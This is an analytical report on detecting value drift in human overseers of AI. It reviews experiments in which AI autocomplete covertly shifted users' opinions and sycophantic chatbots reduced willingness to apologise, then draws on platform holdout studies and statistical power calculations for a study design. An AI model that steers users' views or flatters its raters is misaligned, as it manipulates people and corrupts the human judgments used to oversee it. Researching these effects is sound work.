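AI can also affect people's opinions while they use it for something else. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University ran two experiments with autocomplete software that suggests the next phrase as people write (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had less effect.

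About 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none, and the shift appeared among them too. Seeing the software's proposed wording may therefore affect an overseer's judgments even if they ignore it and write their own evaluations.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's bias, while those of the control group did not. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, one of the co-authors, in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were more likely to report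 sharing its opinion. Neither of the two later experiments measured how long the effect lasted.

In all these cases, researchers chose the opinion that the AI would promote. Flattery can also influence people's moral judgments, even though it doesn't favour any particular opinion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers made the chatbot flattering for some people, so that it endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial systems do, and less agreeable for the rest. People who talked with the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

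This setup is closer to everyday use than one in which a chatbot has secret instructions to change someone's morals. But both groups talked with an AI, so the experiment can't show how either group compares with people who talked with no one. The researchers measured the effects immediately, and only on a conflict in which the participant had a personal stake. Participants also rated the flattering answers as higher in quality. If overseers share that preference, their ratings will reward flattery in the next model.

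Repetition may strengthen this kind of influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. Over 300 trials, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and repeated contact with a biased AI made their own judgments more biased. The task was perceptual rather than moral, but participants learned the AI's bias even though it gave no reasons for its answers.

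### People who label and rate

Unlike most of these participants, overseers evaluate things as their job. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied 410 crowdworkers who labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions, such as ones about vaccines. Workers who saw AI-suggested labels followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. They were no faster than workers without suggestions, but most groups felt more confident in their answers. Each worker took part in a single session with the suggestions on screen, so they might stop deferring to the AI once the suggestions are removed.

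The participants in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) were researchers who chose their labels before seeing the AI's. They changed only about 16% of their decisions and still disagreed with the AI on about 52% of labels. Their expertise may have limited the AI's influence, and so may committing to an answer first.

Few studies seem to return to the same raters over time. Zhang and colleagues did, though they studied scientific rather than moral judgments. The relative importance that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable between the two rounds, but the scores that individuals gave the unchanged idea were much less stable. The team suggests several possible causes, including practice with the rating form, new reading, and a changed sense of what a good idea looks like after seeing the AI's.

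Practice at rating could change people's judgments even without contact with AI. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people who labelled attempts at social influence in text, found signs that annotators became more competent as they worked, especially those who were already experts. If overseers rate material regularly and the holdout group does not, some of the difference between the groups will come from practice rather than from contact with AI. The holdout group would need comparable practice on material written by people.

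### From two weeks to several years

These experiments show that AI can shift lay people's moral judgments in a direction researchers choose, and that some of the shift can last two weeks. But this is not evidence that professional overseers drift over years of ordinary use, when nobody has told the AI to change their values.

Multiplying the short-term effect by the number of conversations would not give a sensible estimate of the long-term effect. If each five-minute conversation lowered a rating by 0.47 points, an overseer who had one every working day would move more than 100 points in a year on a nine-point scale. The effect must level off, fade between conversations or be countered by other influences. A two-week follow-up after one session cannot show which of these happens, but experiments that vary the amount of exposure could help.

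Professional overseers may be harder to influence than crowdworkers and students because they apply written criteria and many are experts in what they judge. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* also argues that labelling persuasive text makes people better at recognising manipulation. In the autocomplete experiments, however, warnings gave no protection, so knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it.

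The effect on a group's moral judgments also depends on whether AI systems push everyone the same way. If a company's overseers all use one model with a slight but consistent moral lean, small shifts in their views could move the group's average. Flattery would instead confirm each person's existing views, so overseers could grow further apart, or just more certain, while the average stayed the same. Comparing only averages would miss that change, so researchers would also need to compare how widely opinions vary within each group and how confidently people hold them.

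## What have technology platforms learned from long-term holdouts?

Technology platforms have withheld advertisements, ranking algorithms and other features from some users for years. They have learned that short tests usually show the direction of an effect correctly but can be far off on its size. Research on X, formerly Twitter, also suggests that turning off an algorithm does not necessarily reverse its effects on users, so a holdout made up of former AI users may not be a true unexposed baseline.

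### Why short tests are not enough

A platform normally tests a change by giving it to a random set of users and comparing them with users without it. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, large platforms run at least 10,000 such tests a year, and most last between three days and three months. If people take longer than that to adapt to a change, the test ends too early to show that adaptation.

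The effect of a change to a platform can reverse over time. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, such as those that demote clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. After two years, they were less active than other users. A one-month test would have made the filters look like a mistake. Effects can also keep growing in the same direction. When the music service Pandora varied how many ads its listeners heard, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

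Complete reversals seem to be rare, though. The experts at the workshop thought published accounts exaggerate how often they happen, because reversals make better stories. An analysis of 200 tests at Netflix found that in 95% of them, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Two months is still a short time, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that few platforms have collected systematic evidence over longer periods. Nobody has established that moral judgments behave like clicks and viewing time. If they do, the two-week persuasion experiments probably show the direction of AI's influence but not its eventual size.

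Platforms also keep holdouts to measure the combined effect of many changes. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide by a company that sells testing software, gives the example of a shopping app that adds ten features, each of which raised revenue by 2% in its own test. The total gain may be only 12%, because some of the measured gains were luck and some features compete with one another. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports that some features the company added over several months even did harm together, although each had helped individually. To catch such effects, most product teams on Facebook's main app withhold all their new features from 1 to 5% of users for six months, then end that holdout and start another with a new group.

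Overseers also accumulate exposure to AI from many sources, including several generations of models, new features in office software, and chatbot-drafted articles. Experiments on single conversations cannot measure their combined effect. A holdout could, although it would not show which sources mattered.

### How a platform runs a holdout

Facebook applies a mathematical function to each new account's ID number to assign it either to the group that sees ads or to the holdout that doesn't. The assignment is effectively random and lasts as long as the account exists. New accounts continually enter both groups, so the holdout does not dwindle to a few long-standing users.

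Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Researchers compared the results of Pandora's experiment with estimates from ordinary records of listeners who happened to hear more or fewer ads. Even after elaborate statistical adjustments, those estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. A company that compared its overseers with people who had chosen to avoid AI would run the same risk.

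Some platforms keep a "clean" control group, which receives none of the changes the company is testing. Engineers have to maintain the old version of the product for this group alongside the new one. If the old version breaks for the 1% of users who still have it, the company may not notice for months, and by then it is comparing the new product with a faulty one. A holdout can also become too expensive. Instagram created a large one when it showed few ads, but as its advertising business grew, it found that it was giving up too much revenue. Statsig reports that shrinking the group took months and risked spoiling the comparison.

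Researchers running long experiments also lose track of participants. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues describe several resulting problems at Microsoft in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*. Many websites recognise a visitor by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, and someone who deletes it may return as a new visitor in the other group. Survivorship bias is another problem, and it arises when a change drives away the people who dislike it, so that only the contented ones are measured. In a study of overseers, those whom AI had made most uneasy might resign, and the rest would appear to have drifted less or differently than the original group.

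### Nine years without ads on Facebook

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users from seeing ads in their main feed. These users do not know they are in a holdout, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a slide presentation by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In 2022 the same team used the group to find out whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. Five of the team's seven members worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, at the time.

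The published version of *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries, about a quarter of whom belonged to the ad-free group. The researchers offered each person a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100, to give up Facebook for a month. Some of those who accepted would later receive the offer for real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate the sum at which half of each group would refuse. This median was $31.95 a month for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them.

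The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from $3.06 lower for people with ads to $1.25 higher. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18, which is about 10% of what people thought a month of Facebook was worth. It is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave open two explanations for this result. Ads may bother people very little, or they may bother people but also bring benefits, such as helping them discover products, that offset the annoyance. The holdout measured only the net effect, so either explanation could be right. An unchanged average among overseers would be ambiguous in the same way.

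The team also checked whether ads had driven away the users who hated them most. If so, the median account age would probably have differed between the remaining users with ads and those without. The medians differed by only 11 days, and both exceeded 11 years. The researchers then added enough imaginary long-standing users to the ad-free group to equalise the medians. The difference between the groups remained insignificant whether they gave these users the lowest or the highest valuations.

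If the median account was more than 11 years old in 2022, at least half of the users had joined before the holdout began in 2013. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that people in the ad-free group had never seen ads in their feed. Any who did see ads before 2013 would be abstainers rather than never-users, and the comparison would miss any lasting effect of those early ads.

The result also applies only to a user who loses ads while everyone else keeps them. If Facebook removed ads for everyone, businesses might charge different prices and the posts in people's feeds might change. A holdout of people who have never used AI would have the same limit in a society where AI is widespread.

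### Twitter's chronological feed

In 2016 Twitter began using machine learning to choose and order the posts in people's main feed. It left a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. By 2020 this control group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the control group with a random 4% of accounts that had the personalized feed.

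They wanted to know whether the algorithm spread some politicians' posts more than others. They collected posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, and counted how many users in each group saw at least one post from a given party between April and August 2020. They measured amplification as

A = (share of the personalized group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached) − 1

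If 20% of users with the personalized feed saw a party's posts and 10% of users with the chronological feed did, A would be 1, or 100%.

Twitter's algorithm amplified every major party studied, some by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one, while in Germany there was no significant difference. For example, it amplified Canada's Conservatives by 167% and its Liberals by 43%, and Britain's Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. It did not generally favour the far left or far right over moderate parties. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues) later found that right-leaning accounts still got greater exposure after Twitter had changed owners.

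The pattern disappeared when Huszár's team looked at politicians one at a time and found no significant relationship between a politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified them. The party and individual results can both be true because politicians' audiences overlap. If the algorithm shows ten politicians from one party to the same 1,000 extra people, the party gains 1,000 readers, but if it shows each of them to a different 1,000, the party gains 10,000. Researchers who study overseers would also have to choose between measuring the average overseer and measuring the verdicts of a whole panel, and the two might not drift together.

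The control group was never fully isolated. People with the chronological feed still read what users with the personalized feed chose to share, and the algorithm had influenced those choices. Huszár and colleagues did not try to correct for this, because no available statistical method could guarantee an unbiased answer for a system as complicated as Twitter. They reported simple comparisons instead, and said that influence between connected users probably made the groups more alike, so the true effects were likely to be larger than the measured ones. This is reasonable, but they did not test it.

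The personalized feed also kept changing, partly because Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve its algorithm. The comparison in 2020 therefore reflected four years of successive algorithms. A comparison with a holdout of overseers would likewise reflect successive versions of the models, because developers replace their models often and might adjust them in response to any drift they found.

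Being in the holdout also led people to use Twitter less. They saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the personalized feed, according to an analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Overseers without AI would similarly get through fewer cases and so get less practice.

### Turning an algorithm on and off

Huszár's team measured only what people saw. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured people's political views, without the platform's cooperation. In summer 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers asked American users which they had, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

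About three quarters of them had started on the algorithmic feed and the rest on the chronological one. The researchers were therefore running two experiments at once, turning the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives the results for three of the questions.

| | Stayed chronological | Algorithm turned on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
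| Average share of Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. The shift was small but statistically significant, at 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policies and current events. Turning it off had almost no effect on the same index (0.02 standard deviations, not significant). Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other side over the seven weeks.

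The accounts that people followed are a plausible explanation for the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the same accounts, so the activists' posts continued to appear in their chronological feed.

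The evidence that the algorithm's effects last comes from comparing two sets of users who had chosen different feeds for themselves, not from turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who started on the chronological feed were somewhat older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might explain some of it. People who had to switch feeds were also slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), though the team's checks suggest this did not produce the results.

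### Why former users make a poor baseline

A company that cannot find never-users might ask half of its overseers to stop using AI and compare them with the other half. If AI's influence lasts after people stop using it, the comparison won't detect it. In the earlier worked example, both halves would still answer 58, so the company would find no gap even though AI had moved everyone's answers by 5 points.

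During the 2020 American election, researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This could mean that the algorithms had little political influence, but the experiment on X suggests another explanation. The algorithms may have already influenced users' attitudes, and the effect may have persisted after the switch.

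An overseer who stops using AI may keep more than a list of followed accounts. They may remember the AI's arguments or still divide up moral problems the way it did, and no setting will undo that. But the effects of exposure may not be permanent. The algorithmic feed was the default on X, so many people on the chronological feed had probably tried it. Yet their views differed from those of people still using the algorithmic feed, and shifted when the algorithm was turned back on. Perhaps their earlier exposure had been brief, or its effects had faded. Leaving a platform may also do more than changing a setting. In a 2018 experiment that Gauthier's team cites, people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized.

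Former users could therefore resemble current users, never-users or anything in between, and researchers would need some never-users for comparison to know which. Studying people who stop using AI can show how much of its influence fades, but not how much there was to begin with. A company that wants an unexposed baseline should recruit people before they are exposed to AI, because it can give them AI later but may be unable to reverse the effects.

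### Separating learning from immediate effects

Someone who judges a case with an AI's suggestion on the screen may be deferring to it for the moment, or their values may have changed over months of use. Google had a similar problem measuring "ad blindness", in which people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them. Showing more ads also changes the number of clicks at once, because there are more ads to click. This immediate effect varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, and those variations can be larger than the effect of learning.

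*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate the learning. In the simpler one, Google shows one group more ads than the other for months, then shows both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced earlier.

The other method gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, Google draws a fresh random set of users from a large pool that sees the usual number of ads, and shows them the higher number for that day only. It then compares them with the group that has seen the higher number all along. Both groups see the same number of ads that day, so any difference between them comes from what they saw before.

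Because Google tracked browser cookies, the results may have come from some peculiarity of cookies that survive for months. Hohnhold's team argued that this was unlikely because a model based on ad quality could predict how users would respond, and a quirk of cookies would probably not vary with ad quality. Google acted on the research, cutting the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years.

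The final-period method would suit overseers well. At regular intervals, the exposed overseers and the holdout could judge the same cases without AI. This would remove momentary deference, so any remaining gap would be better evidence of value drift. The daily method would be harder to copy because a small holdout would soon run out of people who had never used AI. Google's pool was so large that a user rarely spent a day in the experiment.

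Google's measurements also show why the starting date matters. Users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following the curve

L(t) = L∞(1 − e^(−kt))

Here L(t) is the amount of learning after time t, L∞ is the level at which it settles, and k is the rate at which it gets there. If values drift in a similar way, most of the change will come early. If researchers took their first measurements after overseers had used AI for several years, they would see little further change, even if the total effect had been large. A difference-in-differences counts only change after the first measurement, so it would miss most of the drift.

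### What does not carry over

A platform controls what it withholds from a holdout group. Facebook can remove ads from a feed by changing its software, and its records show who saw them. An AI developer can block someone from its own chatbot but cannot remove AI from their phone, newspaper or doctor's office. Even Twitter's holdout group kept receiving algorithmic recommendations in search results, notifications and emails, because the experiment covered only the main feed.

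Facebook and Twitter also assigned people to groups without asking them. Whatever the ethical objections, this gave them groups that represented all their users. Unlike Facebook's ad-free users, overseers would have to know about a ban on AI to follow it, and would presumably have to agree to it. A company could still assign volunteers at random, but it would learn about the kind of overseer who volunteers rather than overseers in general.

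Few AI developers could form holdout groups as large as the platforms'. The Facebook survey needed more than 53,000 people to detect a 10% difference reliably. The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so the same survey with 530 people could have reliably detected only differences of about 100% or more. Repeated ratings on a fine scale would work better with a group of that size, because accepting or refusing an offer conveys little information, but small drifts would still be hard to detect.

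Most platform experiments measure behaviour, such as clicks, visits and time spent, because software records it automatically. Behaviour can be a poor guide to what people value. In the Facebook study, people with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site than people without them, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups thought the site was worth. An overseer's approvals and rejections are also behaviour, and a new rulebook, a tighter deadline or a better tool may change them without changing the overseer's values.

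## How would drift be measured, and how small a drift could be detected?

A company that compared 400 exposed overseers with a holdout of 400 could reliably detect a value drift of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. With 20 people in the holdout, it could reliably detect only drifts of about 10 points or more.

### Running the study

The company first recruits people who could do an overseer's job but have not yet used AI. It needs to recruit more than the study requires, because some will leave. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), only 132 of 1,227 attentive participants completed all five sessions, even though the sessions were at most three days apart.

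Everyone then answers the value questions before anyone starts using AI, preferably in two rounds several months apart to show how much answers vary without exposure. The company probably can't reconstruct this baseline later from its training records because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out, people who rate chatbot answers for training rarely rate the same answer twice.

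After the baseline rounds, a computer assigns each person at random to work with AI or to join the holdout. It waits until then because an overseer who knew they would get a chatbot next month might try one early, and their baseline ratings would then include part of the effect the company wants to measure.

In each later round, both groups answer a fixed set of questions and some new ones. Keswani's team offers a good model. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs of patients each appeared twice in every session, and the other pairs were new random combinations of eight features, such as years on the waiting list and drinks per day. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left so that participants would not recognise the repeats. For overseers, the fixed questions would measure change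 on identical cases, and the new ones would show whether the change extends to cases they could not remember.

Moral judgments are noisy even over short periods. Keswani's participants changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found that 14% of ratings of moral dilemmas switched sides within about a week.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people answer uncontroversial scenarios much more consistently than controversial ones. Uncontroversial questions therefore give more precise measurements, but they cover the views that AI may be least likely to change. A sensible set of questions would include both kinds.

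Both groups should answer without AI and under similar conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during the work could distort their ratings. If exposed overseers answered at the end of a long shift and the holdout group answered on a free morning, tiredness could be mistaken for drift.

Participants should also explain some of their answers in writing, and the people who classify these explanations should not know which group wrote them. An editor may first have to remove remarks about chatbots. The statisticians can work with groups labelled A and B until they have settled on their analysis.

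Before the random assignment, the company should publish its main outcome measure, its method of analysis and the size of gap that will trigger a review. *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance* recommends that medical researchers register such details in advance. Otherwise, a company that found a gap of 5 points could avoid a review by then setting the threshold at 6.

### The estimate and its main assumption

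The difference-in-differences estimator needs only four averages:

drift = (E₂ − E₁) − (H₂ − H₁)

Here E₁ and E₂ are the exposed overseers' average ratings before and after exposure, and H₁ and H₂ are the holdout's. In the earlier worked example, this gives (58 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 5 points.

The estimator relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call this parallel trends and write it as

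E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | exposed] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | holdout]

E[ ] means the average, and Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are a person's earlier and later ratings if they never use AI.

Trends that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another. Suppose the holdout group's score rises from 20 to 30, and the exposed group starts at 50. Without exposure, the exposed group would have reached 60 if it had gained the same number of points, or 75 if it had grown by the same proportion. Groups that start near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

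Random assignment makes parallel trends true apart from chance, whichever scale the company uses. If people choose their own group, the company has to argue that the groups would have moved in parallel without exposure. Researchers often check whether the groups did so before exposure, but Roth and colleagues explain why passing this check is only weak reassurance. For example, boys' and girls' average heights rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, so a study of bar mitzvahs could pass the check and still wrongly conclude that they make boys taller.

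The check before exposure can also miss that the two groups' values were already moving apart. Suppose they were doing so at a steady rate and AI has no effect. If the check has only a 50% chance of detecting the trend, the comparison after exposure has about a 50% chance of showing an effect that does not exist, provided the two periods are equally long and the measurements equally precise.

A better approach is to ask how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes a method by Rambachan and Roth that assumes the failure after exposure is at most M times the largest one seen before it. If the groups' changes had differed by at most 1 point before exposure, setting M to 1 would put the drift between 4 and 6 points, before allowing for sampling error. The range would include zero only if M were at least 5.

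A difference of 1 point in six months could add up to 10 points over five years, so a short baseline cannot support a small M in a long study. A stable baseline also does not rule out a later shock that affects only one group. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) shows that this kind of analysis can certify a spurious effect.

### How precise the estimate is

Suppose the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 20, which measures how widely people differ. Suppose also that a person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, so that people who give high ratings at first mostly still do later. The variance of a person's change is then

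20² + 20² − 2 × 0.7 × 20 × 20 = 240

The standard error of the estimated drift combines this variance for both groups. With 400 people in each, it is

√(240/400 + 240/400) = √1.2 ≈ 1.1 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2.9 to 7.1. With 400 exposed overseers and a holdout of 20, the standard error is

√(240/400 + 240/20) = √12.6 ≈ 3.5 points

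The interval now runs from about −2 to 12, so the same 5-point estimate is compatible with a large drift, no drift, or a small drift in the opposite direction.

The last column of the table gives the true drift that a study would have an 80% chance of distinguishing from zero, which is about 2.8 standard errors. The intervals for the smallest groups should be slightly wider than shown.

| Exposed | Holdout | Standard error | 95% interval around 5 | Reliably detectable drift |
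|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 1.1 | 2.9 to 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 100 | 1.7 | 1.6 to 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 20 | 3.5 | −2.0 to 12.0 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.5 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.9 | −4.6 to 14.6 | 13.7 |

Precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. A study with 40 people in each group is about as precise as one with 400 exposed overseers and a holdout of 20, and adding a million more exposed overseers to the second study would barely help. Detecting small drifts also requires large groups. A drift of 1 point would take almost 3,800 people in each group to detect.

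The assumed correlation of 0.7 is reasonable over weeks or months. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 after about a week. *Moralized Rationality* reports 0.77 for one scale of moral attitudes after two to four months, and *Moral expansiveness short form* reports 0.61 for another after five weeks. The correlation may be lower over several years. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 medical trials that followed patients' own reports of their health for up to two years. The correlations averaged 0.50 and weakened with time. At 0.5, the standard error would rise from 1.1 to 1.4 points with 400 people in each group, and from 3.5 to 4.6 points with a holdout of 20.

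If the company has assigned people at random, it can gain some precision with analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which adjusts each later rating for the first one instead of subtracting the first in full. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* (Clifton, Birks and Clifton, 2018) works through a similar medical example, with a standard deviation of about 22 and a correlation of about 0.7. Detecting a difference of 6.6 points took 170 people per group using only the later scores, 112 using changes, and 87 using ANCOVA. Without random assignment, ANCOVA and difference-in-differences can give different answers because they test different hypotheses, as *The Ancova model for comparing two groups* explains.

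### Choosing a trigger

The gap that triggers a review should be smaller than the drift the company most wants to catch. If the trigger is 5 points and the true drift is also 5, the company will miss it about half the time, because chance will push the estimate below the trigger. A trigger of 3 points works well only in a large study.

| | 400 exposed, 400 holdout | 400 exposed, 20 holdout |
|---|---|---|
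| Chance of a false alarm if there is no drift | 0.6% | 40% |
| Chance of catching a true drift of 5 points | 97% | 71% |

These figures are valid only if people's ratings change independently, but colleagues who talk to each other or follow the same manager may change together. Roth and colleagues recommend calculating standard errors at the level at which researchers assign exposure, so a company that assigns whole teams should treat each team as a unit. If both groups of 400 work in teams of 20, and the rating changes of any two teammates have a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would rise from 1.1 to about 1.5 points.

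If one company's overseers are compared with a holdout elsewhere, a new rulebook at the company could change all of its overseers' judgments at once, and a larger sample would not average that out. The holdout should do comparable work under the same rules, so that AI's influence can be separated from the company's.

### Asking about many values

A company would probably want to ask about honesty, privacy, fairness and much else, but each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) puts the chance of at least one false alarm at almost 10% with two tests and 23% with five. With 20, it would be 64%. Answers to related moral questions are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would probably be lower.

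The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 questions, each would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%. The smallest detectable drift on any one question would rise from 3.1 to 4.2 points with 400 people in each group, and from 9.9 to 13.7 points with a holdout of 20. A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported drifts that are false.

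The company could also combine the questions into one index and use it as the trigger. This avoids the correction, but opposite drifts can cancel out. If overseers became 5 points more tolerant of deception and 5 points less tolerant of privacy violations, an index that gave both equal weight would not move. I think the best compromise is to use an index for each main value and keep the individual questions to work out what has changed.

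### When the average stays the same

Suppose AI makes half of the overseers 10 points more tolerant of a practice and half 10 points less tolerant, regardless of where they started. The average does not change, but the standard deviation rises from 20 to about 22.4. If all the overseers instead adopted the same model's views, their ratings could cluster around an unchanged average.

The company can look for either pattern by comparing the change in each group's standard deviation, but this takes many people. If 400 people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the true standard deviation probably lies between about 18.7 and 21.5. With 20 people, it could be from about 15 to 29, so the company couldn't detect a rise to 22.4.

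Overseers may also change their reasons while their average and spread stay the same. Keswani and colleagues looked for this by fitting a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature of a patient. They then had the models from different sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how well they agreed as

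(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agreed on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score would be 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, and some participants came to rely on fewer features. These changes appeared within two weeks in a study that was not testing exposure to AI, so a company would need the holdout to show how much of any such change is ordinary. The company could also use this score to compare overseers with one another and see whether their criteria were converging.

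### When the question changes its meaning

Measurement invariance is the requirement that both groups understand a question in the same way on both occasions. Medical researchers know that questionnaires about quality of life may not meet it. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes patients with life-threatening diseases who report a stable or improving quality of life, possibly because their illness has changed what they understand by the term.

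*Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* distinguishes three such changes, all of which could affect overseers. Suppose a company measures attitudes to honesty with several questions, one of them about a chatbot that flatters its user. In reconceptualization, overseers come to see flattery as a matter of kindness instead of honesty. In reprioritization, they still connect it with honesty but consider it less important to honesty than before. In recalibration, they use the rating scale differently. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of appalling answers might rate mild flattery 60 instead of 40 while disapproving of it as much as ever.

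Researchers test for these changes with a model in which answers to several questions reflect one underlying attitude. They first check whether the same questions belong together on both occasions. Next they require each question to be linked to the attitude equally strongly both times, and then they require people with the same attitude to choose the same response. If the model fits markedly worse after one of these steps, the corresponding change has probably occurred. If the fit holds at every step, a difference in average scores is better evidence of a real change in attitude. A company would have to use the same steps to compare the exposed group with the holdout.

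The test cannot detect when overseers recalibrate their answers to every question by the same amount, because no stable question is left for comparison. The shift will then look like a change in attitude. Asking people to choose between two cases, as Keswani's team did, avoids this problem, because a uniform shift in how someone uses the rating scale does not affect which case they prefer. Detailed descriptions of cases should also leave less room for reinterpretation than abstract questions about "deception" or "harm".

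Recalibration matters to a developer even when overseers' values have not changed, because a system trained on their numerical ratings will learn from a rating of 60 whatever the overseer meant by it.

### A laboratory with dozens of overseers

Suppose a laboratory has 40 expert overseers and assigns half to a holdout. With one round of questions before exposure and one after, it could reliably detect a drift only if it were about 14 points or larger. If the laboratory instead exposed all 40 and recruited 400 comparable outsiders as the baseline, it could detect a drift of about 7 points. However, it would lose random assignment, and 400 comparable experts who have never used AI may not exist.

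Measuring more often is a cheaper way to detect smaller drifts. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) recommends measuring noisy outcomes several times at short intervals, so that some of the noise averages out. If all the variation in people's changes were noise, four rounds before exposure and four after would halve the standard error, and the divided group of 40 could detect a drift of about 7 points. But some people's values do change more than others', and repeated measurement would not average out those differences. If they made up half the variance, the detectable drift would be about 11 points.

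Several laboratories could pool their overseers. If ten laboratories each randomly split 40 people between the two groups, each group would have 200 people in total. That would be enough to detect an average drift of about 4.3 points if the effect were similar at every laboratory. The pooled result would not show whether any one laboratory's overseers had drifted by that much.

A laboratory that works alone should therefore be careful about reporting that it found no drift. Even if its 20 exposed overseers and 20 holdout members changed by the same amount on average, the 95% interval for the difference between them would extend almost 10 points in either direction.

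## Who would agree to live or work without AI?

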